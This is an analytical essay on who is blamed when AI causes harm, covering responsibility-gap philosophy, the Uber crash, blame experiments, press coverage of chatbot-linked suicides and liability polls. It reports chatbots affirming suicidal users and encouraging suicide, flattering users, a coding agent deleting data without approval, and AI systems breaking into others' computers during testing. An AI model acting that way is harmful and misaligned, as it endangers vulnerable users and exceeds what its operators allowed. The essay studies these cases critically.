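Some philosophers think the problem is smaller than it looks. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that our practice of holding others responsible is flexible enough to cover new technology. On such a view, it is too strict to assume that machines can't be responsible, because people hold each other responsible in many ways besides punishment. Demanding an explanation from a system, correcting it or taking it out of service might count as holding it responsible. These responses may do little for the victim, however. Retraining a chatbot might prevent another death, but it is a poor substitute for an apology from someone who understands what happened.

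Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks those who believe in such gaps to explain exactly when they occur and why they are bad. In an argument discussed by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI to bridges, which sometimes collapse through no one's fault. Society accepts this if engineers have kept the risk as low as they can and haven't exposed anyone to an unfair share of it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* likewise argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap need not be a problem.

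The bridge comparison is partly persuasive, since people don't usually demand a culprit for every accident. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that it works only if we already know what counts as reasonable care, which is the hardest question. Engineers and courts have had a long time to settle that for bridges. They are still arguing about it for AI systems whose behaviour depends on developers, deployers and users together. Until they agree, it will be hard to tell a blameless accident from a careless one.

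### Are there too many responsible parties?

Kiener thinks harms caused by AI usually have too many responsible people, not too few. For him, being responsible means owing others an answer, which may be an explanation, an acknowledgement or sometimes an apology. A person owes an answer if they helped cause a harm that they had a duty to guard against, even if they did nothing wrong. Williams's lorry driver therefore owes the child's parents an answer, even without declaring anything first.

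In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that speeds up a self-driving car when the road looks clear, but the software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a safe stretch. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. Together, the software and tyres cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. Carol and Dan each owe an answer, even though the other also contributed. So do the testers, regulators and safety consultants who played a part. But victims can't realistically question everybody, and picking out a few people would be arbitrary.

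This reply is the most useful one for understanding the experiments. It fits the separate ratings given by Carro and Lagnado's participants, who didn't seem to treat responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided.

Kiener's argument doesn't refute Matthias, though, because it concerns who must answer for a harm, not who deserves blame. A crash could leave twenty people who owe an explanation and none who deserves blame. Kiener accepts that some readers will still see a gap, but challenges them to say why anyone would need blame once everyone had given a proper answer. One possible reason, from Danaher, is that people want retribution and an honest explanation may not satisfy them.

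### The Uber crash and the moral crumple zone

The debate about responsibility gaps can distract from the opposite danger, that one person gets too much blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the nearest human operator of a highly automated system can end up taking the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

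People often apply the term to the death of Elaine Herzberg. On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel and take over if necessary. Vasquez was looking down shortly before the crash, and investigators found that her phone had been streaming a television show.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated and found many other failures. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Uber had not designed it to allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The company had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the car drove itself, and a few months before the crash it had cut the crew from two people to one.

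In its 2019 report, the board named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It said the contributing factors included Uber's weak safety culture and poor supervision of its operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's lax oversight.

The legal consequences were much more one-sided. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks, and in 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023, after Uber had sold its self-driving unit, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

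Vasquez fits Elish's idea only partly. She could have watched the road, and the board thought that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. But her job was to watch a road for hours while almost nothing went wrong, which people do badly, and Uber had removed the colleague who might have helped her stay alert. She deserved some blame, but it is much harder to justify her being the only one to face a criminal charge.

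Vasquez and Uber had both made avoidable mistakes, so there was no responsibility gap here. The case shows how a company can escape punishment even when investigators have documented its failures. The public may not have wanted this outcome. When Awad and colleagues gave a nationally representative sample of Americans stories much like this one, people blamed the human only slightly more than the machine. The different outcomes for Vasquez and Uber probably owe more to criminal law than to public opinion, since it is easier to charge a person who looked away than a company that planned badly.

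After Herzberg's death, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. This looks a little like the private revenge that Danaher feared, although the vans belonged to Waymo, not the company whose car killed her, and some attackers may have had other grievances.

### Does the public see a gap?

Markus Kneer and Markus Christen tested Sparrow's example on people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), they report that participants were quite willing to hold the autonomous weapon morally responsible for the war crime. Participants also partly excused the humans who worked with it, and strongly wanted someone to be punished.

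These people seem to agree with half of the gap argument. They accept that humans are less responsible for what an autonomous machine does, but not that the machine can't be responsible. So they assign the machine the responsibility that philosophers think has vanished.

Participants in the bank-hacking study reasoned in a similar way. Carro and Lagnado found that when Henry asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, people rated the AI's ability to foresee the outcome at 68 out of 100 and Henry's at 38. In their written explanations, 26% mentioned intention or foresight and 20% mentioned autonomy. These are close to Matthias's conditions for responsibility, which participants thought the AI met better than the user did.

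Lima, Cha and colleagues ran two studies with 3,559 participants for *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021). People wanted to punish automated agents even though they didn't think the agents had mental states, and they doubted that punishment would deter the agents or give them what they deserved. They were also unwilling to let AI systems own assets or have physical independence, which legal punishment would require, since a robot without assets can't pay a fine.

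This is the best evidence for something like Danaher's retribution gap. People wanted to punish and recognised that punishing the obvious target wouldn't satisfy that desire. But some of them may not have meant "punish" literally. They may have said that a machine deserves punishment to express that what happened was wrong, much as people curse a computer that loses their work.

Neither study shows that people perceive a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. Showing this would require participants to say that a harm was wrong, that everyone involved had taken proper care, and that nobody, including the machine, was to blame. Most experiments can't produce this answer because their stories include a criminal request or a careless developer. A better test would describe a well-designed, well-supervised system that still kills someone, and offer "nobody" as an answer alongside the human and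 the machine.

Even a perfect survey could not settle whether anyone deserves blame. Danaher cites experiments in which people held a robot less responsible when it looked less human or when it explained what it was doing. Neither fact has much to do with whether the robot could have acted otherwise. If most people blamed a robot because it looked human, they would still be mistaken.

Surveys can still test parts of the philosophers' arguments. Danaher predicts that people will look for someone to punish, and the evidence supports this. Matthias says that blaming people for what they couldn't control conflicts with "our sense of justice", which is partly a claim about what people think. If most people didn't object to holding a careful manufacturer responsible, he could still argue that they ought to, but he could no longer appeal to a shared sense of justice. Surveys can also show whether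 people would accept a remedy such as command responsibility, which matters if leaving the gap open would damage trust in the law.

### Blame as a sign of what went wrong

Even if blaming an AI system is a mistake, it might be a useful one. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, suggest that investigators treat it as evidence about where a system failed. The two researchers, from the University of Victoria in Canada, agree that AI can't be morally responsible. They sort complaints into three kinds:

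- *Ignorance* ("I don't know how it works") suggests that the designers or deployers have explained too little.
- *Diminished control* ("I couldn't change what it decided") suggests that an institution has given the system too much authority.
- *Condemnation* ("the AI is unethical") suggests that the system has broken a norm that people care about, so a technical repair may not be enough.

Their main example is a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth. In 2023 the families of patients who had died alleged that an algorithm called nH Predict had refused care that doctors had approved, and that UnitedHealth kept using it despite knowing that it had a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says human reviewers made every coverage decision. A relative who complains that "the algorithm overruled the doctor" is blaming software, but an investigator could use the complaint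 to ask who gave the software that power, and whether reviewers could and did disagree with it. Jer Crane's complaint that the coding agent acted "entirely on its own initiative" similarly raises the question of who let it delete data without approval.

One objection to blaming AI is that it helps companies. In Wasserziehr's *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, a philosopher of technology argues that the more people humanise AI systems, the more easily their creators can dodge responsibility. Killoran and Park also warn that institutions may hide behind the claim that "the algorithm made the decision", but they argue that dismissing blame of AI as irrational discards information. That is reasonable advice for an investigator, but the public and juries hear the same complaints and may take them at face value. The mock-jury evidence on blame leakage suggests that this would sometimes hurt users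 and victims, though less often than the headline figure implies.

Blame is also unreliable evidence of what went wrong. If people blame a robot more because it looks human, many complaints might reflect its appearance more than a fault. A well-hidden failure, such as a hiring algorithm that rejects older applicants, might attract no complaints. Killoran and Park give no evidence yet that sorting complaints in this way finds the real cause faster or more often. An insurer or hospital could test this by classifying complaints before an investigation and comparing the classifications with what the investigators find.

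## Whom does press coverage of chatbot-linked deaths blame?

Journalists covering chatbot-linked deaths mostly describe the chatbot's behaviour as the cause and treat the company as accountable. They seem to rarely blame the user or the parents openly in news articles, though nobody has counted how often they do. The evidence is mainly one review of 71 articles and a collection of headlines, so it shows more about what journalists write than about what readers conclude.

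### The main cases

A Belgian father of two in his thirties died by suicide in early 2023, after six weeks of intensive conversations with Eliza, a chatbot on an app called Chai. He had become very anxious about the climate, and his wife was worried about his mental state before he began talking to Eliza. Belga News Agency (2023) reported that she was convinced he would still be alive without the chatbot, and that his psychiatrist agreed. The newspaper La Libre, which saw the chat logs, found that Eliza almost always went along with his reasoning and did not try to dissuade him when he mentioned suicide. Belgium's secretary of state for digitalisation, Mathieu Michel, emphasised the company's responsibility, saying that publishers could not use technology to avoid their responsibilities.

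Some early coverage blamed the wrong product. The headline of The Brussels Times' *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023) named OpenAI's chatbot, but the chatbot involved, Eliza, used EleutherAI's open-source model GPT-J. The newspaper corrected its statement that OpenAI had developed the technology, but a public database of AI incidents still carries the original headline. The OECD's partly AI-generated entry on the death (2023) names GPT-J in one place and calls Eliza "ChatGPT-based" in another.

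Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024. He had spent months talking to a Character.AI chatbot named after a character from *Game of Thrones*, and he messaged it on his last day. A therapist had recently diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that he had become obsessed with the chatbot. The New York Times covered the case in Roose's *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?* (2024), whose title presents the technology as possibly to blame.

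Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. Fortune (2025) said in an early report that OpenAI's systems had identified 377 messages as self-harm content. The family alleges that the company detected how serious the conversations were and failed to step in. OpenAI first offered its sympathy and said it was reviewing the lawsuit.

OpenAI formally responded in November. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported the company's position that ChatGPT had not caused Raine's death and had directed him to help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reported that OpenAI accused him of breaking its terms of use and working around its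 safety filters. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, says the company released the model, GPT-4o, despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users.

In August 2025 a 56-year-old former technology executive in Connecticut killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate later sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid beliefs about her. Adams took no part in the conversations, so the main victim was someone other than the user, as in most of the laboratory stories. But *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), which models such harms using reported cases, categorizes this case as suicide and records her death as part of the outcome.

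Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh in Lebanon, died on April 22, 2026. Within two weeks, his parents were warning other families about children's emotional conversations with AI, according to Libnanews' *Ce qui ne vit pas ne peut pas aimer* ("What is not alive cannot love", 2026). In October they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. The family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that ChatGPT drew him, unprompted, into bleak philosophical conversations, that he had no history of mental illness, and that police found no family or emotional cause. His father describes the conversations similarly in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. No court has yet tested these allegations.

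### What 71 news articles said

Hudon and colleagues' *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026) is the only systematic study of this coverage. The researchers searched Google News, with some extra Google searches, for terms such as "ChatGPT suicide" and "AI chatbot psychosis". They screened the first 100 news results for each query and kept articles in English or French that described a specific case of psychiatric harm. Of 214 articles, 71 qualified, covering 36 cases. Two people coded each article and settled disagreements by discussion.

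The table gives the results most relevant to blame. The totals differ because some articles have no entry for some questions.

| Question | Answer | Articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What did the article mainly describe as the cause? | The AI system's behaviour | 45 of 61 |
| | The company or its design choices | 8 of 61 |
| | Mixed or unclear | 6 of 61 |
| | A failure by regulators or the platform | 2 of 61 |
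| How did it word the causal claim? | "Alleged" | 33 of 61 |
| | "Contributed to" | 14 of 61 |
| | "Caused" | 5 of 61 |
| Did it mention earlier mental illness? | Yes, explicitly | 12 of 71 |
| | It implied some | 4 of 71 |
| | It said there was none | 8 of 71 |
| Did it acknowledge other explanations? | Yes | 4 of 61 |
| What was its main evidence? | Chat logs or screenshots | 34 of 61 |
| | Family testimony | 8 of 61 |
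| | A lawsuit or complaint | 7 of 61 |
| | Police or medical records | 1 of 61 |
| Did it mention a lawsuit? | Yes | 42 of 45 |

Articles named the AI's behaviour as the main cause more than five times as often as they named the company. But the coders recorded causes, and a reporter can write that a chatbot's replies harmed someone while also faulting the company that released it. Hudon and colleagues found that articles often presented the story as one of corporate negligence or gaps in regulation, and 51 of 60 included calls for regulation. None of the reported categories for the main cause covers the user or the family, so the study can't show how often articles blamed them.

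Hudon and colleagues expected many articles to make stronger causal claims than their evidence supported. The problem was more in what the articles left out than in their wording. Only five said outright that a chatbot had caused the harm, and more than half used "alleged", but 57 of 61 acknowledged no other explanation. Many mentioned stresses in the person's life, usually in vague terms, so reporters may have treated these as background and not as possible causes.

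The word "alleged" is also a limited safeguard against blaming the chatbot. Readers learn that the claim is unproven, but if the article names no other possible cause, they still have no other explanation to consider.

The figure for lawsuits is probably inflated. If the 26 articles without an entry mentioned no lawsuit, the share would fall from 93% to 59%, which would still be a majority. The percentages also count articles, so a case that many outlets covered has more influence than one that appeared once. (The paper's abstract calls some of these articles "cases".)

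The search went back to November 2022, but every article in the review was published between September 16, 2025, and January 19, 2026. The review therefore leaves out the first reports on the Belgian man, Setzer and Raine, and all coverage of Habib. Two-thirds of the articles came from American outlets. More than half of the articles with a recorded outcome concerned a suicide, but the researchers had used "suicide" as a search term, and newspapers are unlikely to report conversations that end safely.

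Only 18 of the 71 articles included crisis resources such as a helpline. (In the United States, anyone having suicidal thoughts can call or text 988. In Belgium the number is 1813.)

### Complaints and chat logs as sources

A legal complaint is convenient for a reporter because, as Hudon and colleagues point out, it comes with a structured story, identifiable parties and documents. But it presents one side's case. When Tech Justice Law announced the Habib lawsuit and two others, Gibson's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026), on a South African technology site, opened by repeating the law firm's press release almost word for word.

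Defendants usually give their account later than plaintiffs do. OpenAI formally answered the Raine lawsuit about three months after it was filed. People who read only the August reports got a detailed account from the family and a sentence of sympathy from the company. OpenAI could have said more at the time, but a company facing a lawsuit has good reasons to wait.

Lawyers also use the coverage. The Tech Justice Law Project (2024) presented the New York Times report on Setzer alongside its own complaint. In complaints, lawyers probably blame companies and their executives because families can sue them. Habib's parents, for example, could name Sam Altman as a defendant but not ChatGPT.

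Chat logs may direct blame toward the AI. A log looks like a conversation between two people, one of them giving bad advice. It doesn't show who trained the model, what tests the company ran or which safeguards it left out. Even researchers describe the software as if it were a person. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), a study of conversations quoted in complaints against OpenAI, describes ChatGPT as commenting on users' messages and emphasising points to them. It also finds that the chatbot could match the tone of a conversation without addressing what was about to happen. Readers who see only the fluent replies may think the software understood the danger and chose to ignore it.

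News reports also quote only selected parts of chat logs. OpenAI argued that a "full reading" of Raine's chat history supported its side, while his family's complaint relied on the exchanges that looked worst for the company. Both could be quoting accurately, because a system can direct someone to help many times and still give dangerous replies in between.

In the review, the 34 articles that relied mainly on logs were fairly cautious, with 23 using "alleged" and only one using "caused". Two of the eight that relied on family testimony used "caused". These numbers are too small to show that the source affects the wording, but they don't suggest that logs make reporters more willing to state a cause as fact.

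### Who is the subject of the headline?

Pagad's *An AI chatbot pushed a Belgian man to suicide, it seems* (2023) makes the chatbot the subject of an active verb, then ends with a hedge. The Brussels Times' headline on the same death made the man the subject and reported only that he died after exchanges with a chatbot. That headline was more careful about the cause, though it named the wrong chatbot.

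Coverage of Habib's death shows that a headline can blame a different party from the article below it. The headline on *تفاصيل دعوى ضد OpenAI.. فى لبنان* (2026), from the Egyptian newspaper Youm7, says in Arabic that ChatGPT caused the death of a young Lebanese man, but the summary says only that his family accuses OpenAI of causing it. The headline on LBCI's *عائلة ماتياس حبيب تقاضي OpenAI بتهمة التسبب بوفاته* (2026) says that the family is suing OpenAI but holds ChatGPT responsible for not intervening when it knew he was a minor.

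Other headlines focus on people. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026) focuses on the chief executive in covering a young woman's death. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) begins with the user, then mentions her mother's lawsuit against OpenAI. That wording doesn't assign a cause, but it may suggest one by mentioning her ChatGPT conversation and her suicide together.

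News outlets can also write quite different headlines about the same court filing. When OpenAI answered the Raines' lawsuit, Bloomberg Law wrote that the company said ChatGPT was not to blame. The Guardian ran Booth's *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology* (2025). Both describe OpenAI's position accurately, but the first presents the company as defending its product and the second as accusing a dead teenager. I expect the second to make readers angrier with OpenAI.

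Some headlines frame blame as a question about the software. A year after the first report on Setzer, Barron (2025) returned to the case in The New York Times Magazine under the headline "Can the Chatbot Be Held Responsible?" Legally it cannot, and Setzer's mother had sued companies. The headline of an essay on the case by Turkle and Pataranutaporn gives the boy a single romantic motive, which guidance on reporting suicide discourages. The essay itself, unlike its headline, criticises the chatbots' creators, who "encourage us to believe these products have empathy".

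Headlines often make technology sound slightly human. *AnthroScore* (2024) measures how likely a language model is to replace a technology's name with "he" or "she" rather than "it". News headlines scored higher than research paper abstracts, even when compared only with abstracts of papers that news articles had cited. Typical verbs in the most human-sounding headlines included "say", "hire", "beat" and "fool". However, the study covered headlines about AI in general and did not measure blame.

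Nobody seems to have tested whether the wording of a report on a chatbot-linked death changes whom readers blame. The study with the closest design is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), whose participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility before and after the main part of the study. Its examples were mild, such as a student who copies a wrong answer from an AI system into maths homework, and people may react very differently to a child's death.

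In the experiments described earlier, calling a machine an "autonomous robot" led people to blame it only slightly more. If headlines work similarly, one active verb would change blame only slightly. But news readers see many such headlines, and often nothing else about the case. An experiment could give people the same article under the headlines "ChatGPT caused the death", "OpenAI caused the death" and "Family sues after death", then ask them to rate separately how much they blame the chatbot, the company, the user and the parents.

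### A vulnerable user or a defective product?

Lawyers for the families describe chatbots as defective products. In a November statement quoted by Fortune (2025), Matthew Bergman of the Social Media Victims Law Center called ChatGPT a product "designed to blur the line between tool and companion". The press release on the Habib lawsuit, in which Bergman is also involved, calls ChatGPT a "dangerous and defective product". Both statements trace the harm to decisions OpenAI made before the user opened the app.

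OpenAI's answer to the Raines' complaint draws attention instead to the user's earlier suicidal thoughts, his misuse of the product and the people around him. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports the company's statement that he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. The statement invites readers to ask who else could have helped, though it doesn't directly accuse his parents.

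The two sides therefore argue over any history of mental illness. In a statement published by Al Jadeed (2026), Habib's parents said he was healthy and happy and had no such history. Readers who believe this have one fewer rival explanation for his death. When a history is known, as with Raine, the company can present it as the more likely cause.

However, a user's vulnerability doesn't have to reduce the company's blame. In the Path Model, a company that knows a user is in danger deserves more blame because it can better foresee the harm. This is why the 377 messages that OpenAI's systems identified matter. They can make the user seem more fragile, but also make the company seem more careless. Whether readers see both depends on whether the article reports what the company knew, and most articles in the review did not even report whether the person had been ill before.

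### Do readers blame the user or the parents?

There appear to be no studies of reader comments on these deaths, so nobody knows how often readers blame the parents or the person who died. The closest work is *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), which examined what Character.AI users write on Reddit about intimate role-play. When discussing who was responsible for a chatbot's output, these users typically named themselves, the platform's developers or the person who had created the character, whom most blame experiments leave out. They didn't typically name the software or anyone's parents. But these users were explaining odd or unwanted replies in a hobby they enjoyed, so their views may not carry over to a death.

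Readers disagreed about blame in the comments under two articles on Techdirt, an American technology blog. One wrote that a malfunctioning tool is the manufacturer's responsibility. Another replied that blaming a language model makes no more sense than blaming a coin that someone flips before making a decision, and that nobody would sue the mint. A commenter who had lost a friend worried that blaming others takes away the agency of the person who died. Another complained that news reports rarely mention conditions in a teenager's home, which comes close to blaming the parents. These comments are not good evidence of public opinion, because people who comment on a technology blog are a small and unusual group and both articles had argued against blaming AI.

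Parents seem to expect to be blamed. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) quotes Habib's father: "We felt that our son is totally safe." He was describing what the family knew at the time, but the remark also serves as a defence for some readers who will wonder whether the parents were at fault. In the Path Model's terms, he is saying that they could not have foreseen the danger. Researchers could test how well this defence works by telling some participants that the parents had never heard of any risk and telling others that the parents had read a warning.

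### Can reporters say what caused a suicide?

Critics object that this coverage gives a single cause for suicides that specialists can't explain so simply. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* draws on interviews with psychiatrists who lost patients without warning. It cites a review finding that about half of people who died by suicide had denied any such intention in the preceding week or month. The article argues that if doctors who know a patient can't see a suicide coming, journalists and lawyers shouldn't be confident that a chatbot caused it. It also notes that many people use chatbots and that people in distress look for someone to talk to, so some people who die by suicide will have used one shortly beforehand, whether or not it did any harm.

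Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* adds that reporters concentrate on the chat logs and neglect earlier warning signs, as in Raine's case, and that they overlook people who credit a chatbot with saving their lives. It cites a survey in which over 90% of young people who used chatbots for mental health support found them helpful. The survey is relevant to whether chatbots do more good than harm, but it provides little evidence about rare disasters, since a product can help most people and still be dangerous to a few.

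The argument about prediction is weaker than it looks, because researchers have shown that smoking causes lung cancer even though nobody can predict which smokers will get it. They compared large numbers of people who smoked with people who didn't. This debate lacks equivalent evidence for chatbots. Hudon and colleagues stress that news reports can't show how common such harms are, because nobody knows how many users had similar conversations and came to no harm. The critics are therefore right that the coverage doesn't establish a cause, but they would go too far if they concluded that the chatbot made no difference.

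Journalists state a single cause less often than the critics suggest. Only 5 of the 61 articles in the review used the word "caused", although Techdirt objects to the narrative that "Chatbot X caused Person Y to die". The complaint that articles neglect other explanations has much better support, because 57 of the 61 acknowledged none. Reporters can fix this, even when covering a lawsuit, by saying that suicide usually has several causes, that the person had been ill or under stress, and that nobody can know what would have happened without the chatbot.

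Some of Techdirt's own readers made a strong case for the coverage. One wrote that we can't know whether an AI caused a suicide, but we can know whether the company was negligent. People don't usually blame a psychiatrist whose patient dies by suicide, but they would if the psychiatrist had encouraged it. On this view, chat logs and internal records are evidence about a company's conduct, even if no one can settle why the person died. They can show how its software responded to a person in crisis, what the company had detected and whether staff had warned about the model before its release.

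That evidence can also help the company. If ChatGPT directed Raine to help more than 100 times, its safeguards worked to some extent, but they were inadequate if it also continued conversations that OpenAI's systems had identified as dangerous. A reader can weigh both points without deciding what caused his death.

Reporters can also collect their own evidence. After the Belgian man's death, journalists at the newspaper De Standaard created a chatbot on the Chai app and wrote to it as if they were depressed. It tried to cheer them up a few times, but later encouraged suicide. The test couldn't show what led to the man's death, and it was too small to show how often the app failed. But it was good evidence that the product was unsafe, and it didn't depend on a grieving family, a lawyer's selection of messages or a theory about the man's state of mind.

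For a company to be liable for negligence, it must have been careless and its carelessness must have contributed to the harm. A newspaper can fairly report that a company ignored a known danger while leaving open whether that led to a particular death. Readers can easily miss this distinction in headlines, and may take "OpenAI ignored warnings" and "ChatGPT killed a teenager" to mean the same thing.

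## Whom do survey respondents and real juries hold to account?

In recent polls, most people hold the company responsible when a chatbot harms someone, and few choose the user or the parents. Two American juries have made technology companies pay for harm involving their products, although one jury put most of the fault on the user. No jury seems to have decided a chatbot-death case yet.

### Potential jurors and chatbot suicides

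DOAR (2026), a consultancy that advises lawyers on litigation, surveyed 1,010 jury-eligible people across all 50 American states. Two-thirds said that companies should bear responsibility when their chatbots play a role in a suicide. More than three-quarters supported safeguards such as stopping chatbots from discussing suicide methods or passing worrying conversations to human reviewers.

DOAR's announcement doesn't give the exact wording or percentages, or specify whether respondents could also blame the user or the parents. The phrase "play a role" also assumes the point that the two sides in these lawsuits dispute most. Someone could agree with the statement and still accept OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT did not cause Adam Raine's death.

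Older respondents were more likely to hold the companies responsible, and regular AI users were less likely to do so. These could be the same finding, since younger adults use chatbots more for emotional support. It is also unclear whether using AI makes people more lenient or whether people who distrust AI companies avoid their products.

*Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults about harm rather than blame. For people seeking support with depression, 36% said chatbots do more to hurt and 17% said they do more to help. The figures were 39% and 19% for loneliness, and 29% and 22% for stress. About three in ten respondents were unsure in each case.

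Pew's age differences run the same way as DOAR's only among people who chose either "hurt" or "help". In that group, 80% of adults aged 65 and over and 64% of those under 30 said chatbots do more to hurt people with depression. Among all respondents, the shares were 32% and 41%, but 46% of the older group were unsure, compared with 20% of the younger one. If unsure people felt they had to take a side in DOAR's survey, that could explain some of its age difference. Or young people may see the danger but expect users to look after themselves.

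### Choosing one party to blame

Some polls outside the United States made people choose who was most responsible. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (2026) asked about harm to young chatbot users. In Britain, YouGov asked about AI systems that broke into other organisations' computers while their makers were testing them. An earlier YouGov survey from 2024 asked consumers in 17 markets about company chatbots that give customers wrong information.

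| Harm | Sample | Who is most responsible? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots harm young people | 1,454 Canadians | AI companies 56%, parents 12%, young people themselves 9%, government 8% |
| AI systems break into other organisations' computers | British public | Company that built and deployed the AI 56%, individual researchers or engineers 14%, government or regulators 8%, the organisation whose systems the AI entered 7% |
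| A company's chatbot gives wrong information | More than 18,000 consumers in 17 markets | Company using the chatbot 54%, its developer 26%, customers 3%, nobody 3% |

The Canadian poll is the most relevant to chatbot deaths because it listed the company, the parents and the young user together. More than four times as many people chose the companies as chose the parents. But the question was only about young people, and respondents might expect more of an adult user. The British poll was about an AI that broke into other systems when nobody outside the company was using it, so the company was an obvious choice.

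Of the three, only the 17-market survey separates the deployer from the developer, and people chose the deployer about twice as often. A company that gives its customers a chatbot has chosen to let it answer on the company's behalf. The result may not apply to a chatbot like ChatGPT, whose developer also deploys it, or to a coding agent whose user gave it access to a database.

These polls record each respondent's first choice, not how they would divide the blame. A Canadian who would give companies 40% of the blame, parents 35% and the young person 25% counts fully towards the companies' 56%. The Centre overstates its result by treating it as an "unambiguous democratic mandate" for legal duties on companies, because 44% of respondents didn't choose the companies, and those who did may still have thought parents were partly responsible.

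People can also want a company to be liable without blaming it most. In the British poll, 64% supported making companies legally liable for damage their AI systems cause, 8 points more than the share who named the company as most responsible.

### How the question changes the answer

None of these forced-choice results gives a figure for the AI itself, but Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked about it directly in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. Of the 2,519 Americans they surveyed, about 65% agreed that generative AI systems "should be held responsible" for the consequences of their decisions, and 11% disagreed.

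Only 20% of the same sample agreed that these systems can tell right from wrong. So at least 45% thought AI should be responsible without agreeing that it can tell the difference. Under Malle and colleagues' theory, an AI that can't tell the difference can't be blamed, because blame requires an agent to understand norms. Some respondents may have agreed that AI should be responsible because they thought someone should answer for its decisions and the survey named no company they could choose instead.

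A party can look much less responsible when people rank the parties than when they judge each one separately. Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026) reports that only 12% ranked the platform first among four parties responsible for harmful political content made by AI. Another 32% ranked it second and may well have thought it very responsible, so the ranking doesn't support the claim in the title.

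In the same period, Verasight asked 1,000 Americans whether companies have any responsibility for how their products affect customers' health, and 91% said they have at least some (*Companies share responsibility for customer health*, 2026). It is much easier to say that a company has some responsibility than to put it ahead of three others. But the format can't explain the whole gap between 12% and 91%, because the questions also covered different subjects.

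Agreement was almost as high in the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin*. The institute and YouGov asked 2,000 Americans whether parents should be able to sue an AI company when its product had contributed to a child's suicide, psychosis or similar harm, and 90 percent agreed. The question involves the most sympathetic kind of victim, assumes that the product contributed to the harm and covers only the right to sue. A person could support that right for every grieving family and still think most of them should lose.

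The answer options probably mattered too. Respondents could agree or disagree, strongly or somewhat, and only two of the 2,000 gave no opinion. In the Pew survey, which let people say they weren't sure, around three in ten did.

People may also agree with general statements that favour the company. ABA Journal reported a survey of jury-eligible Americans in which 84% agreed that people too often blame others for their problems instead of taking personal responsibility. That view is compatible with the 90% support for a right to sue, and neither result predicts what a person would decide about a particular death.

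The comparisons above also mix different countries, harms and years. A cleaner test would randomly split one sample and ask each group a different question about the same death. One group might hear that the chatbot "played a role" and another that the family alleges it did. If support for company responsibility fell sharply in the second group, the usual polls would overstate how well families might do in court.

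### The driver and Tesla

In a trial, lay people judge a particular event. The clearest case in which they divided fault between a user and a technology company is the Florida jury's verdict on a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver, George McGee, and 33% to Tesla, leaving none for the two bystanders.

Tesla blamed McGee alone and, according to CBT News, argued that the car had no defect. The plaintiffs' lawyers said that the company could have designed Autopilot differently. Their two main arguments, according to Marquette University Law School, were that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and that its system for checking that drivers were paying attention was inadequate. They also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the car could do more than it can.

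Like participants in Beckers and colleagues' driving research, the jury held a distracted driver more responsible than the manufacturer. But unlike those participants, the jury could not assign fault to the car, so Tesla's 33% may include some blame that people in an experiment would have given to Autopilot itself.

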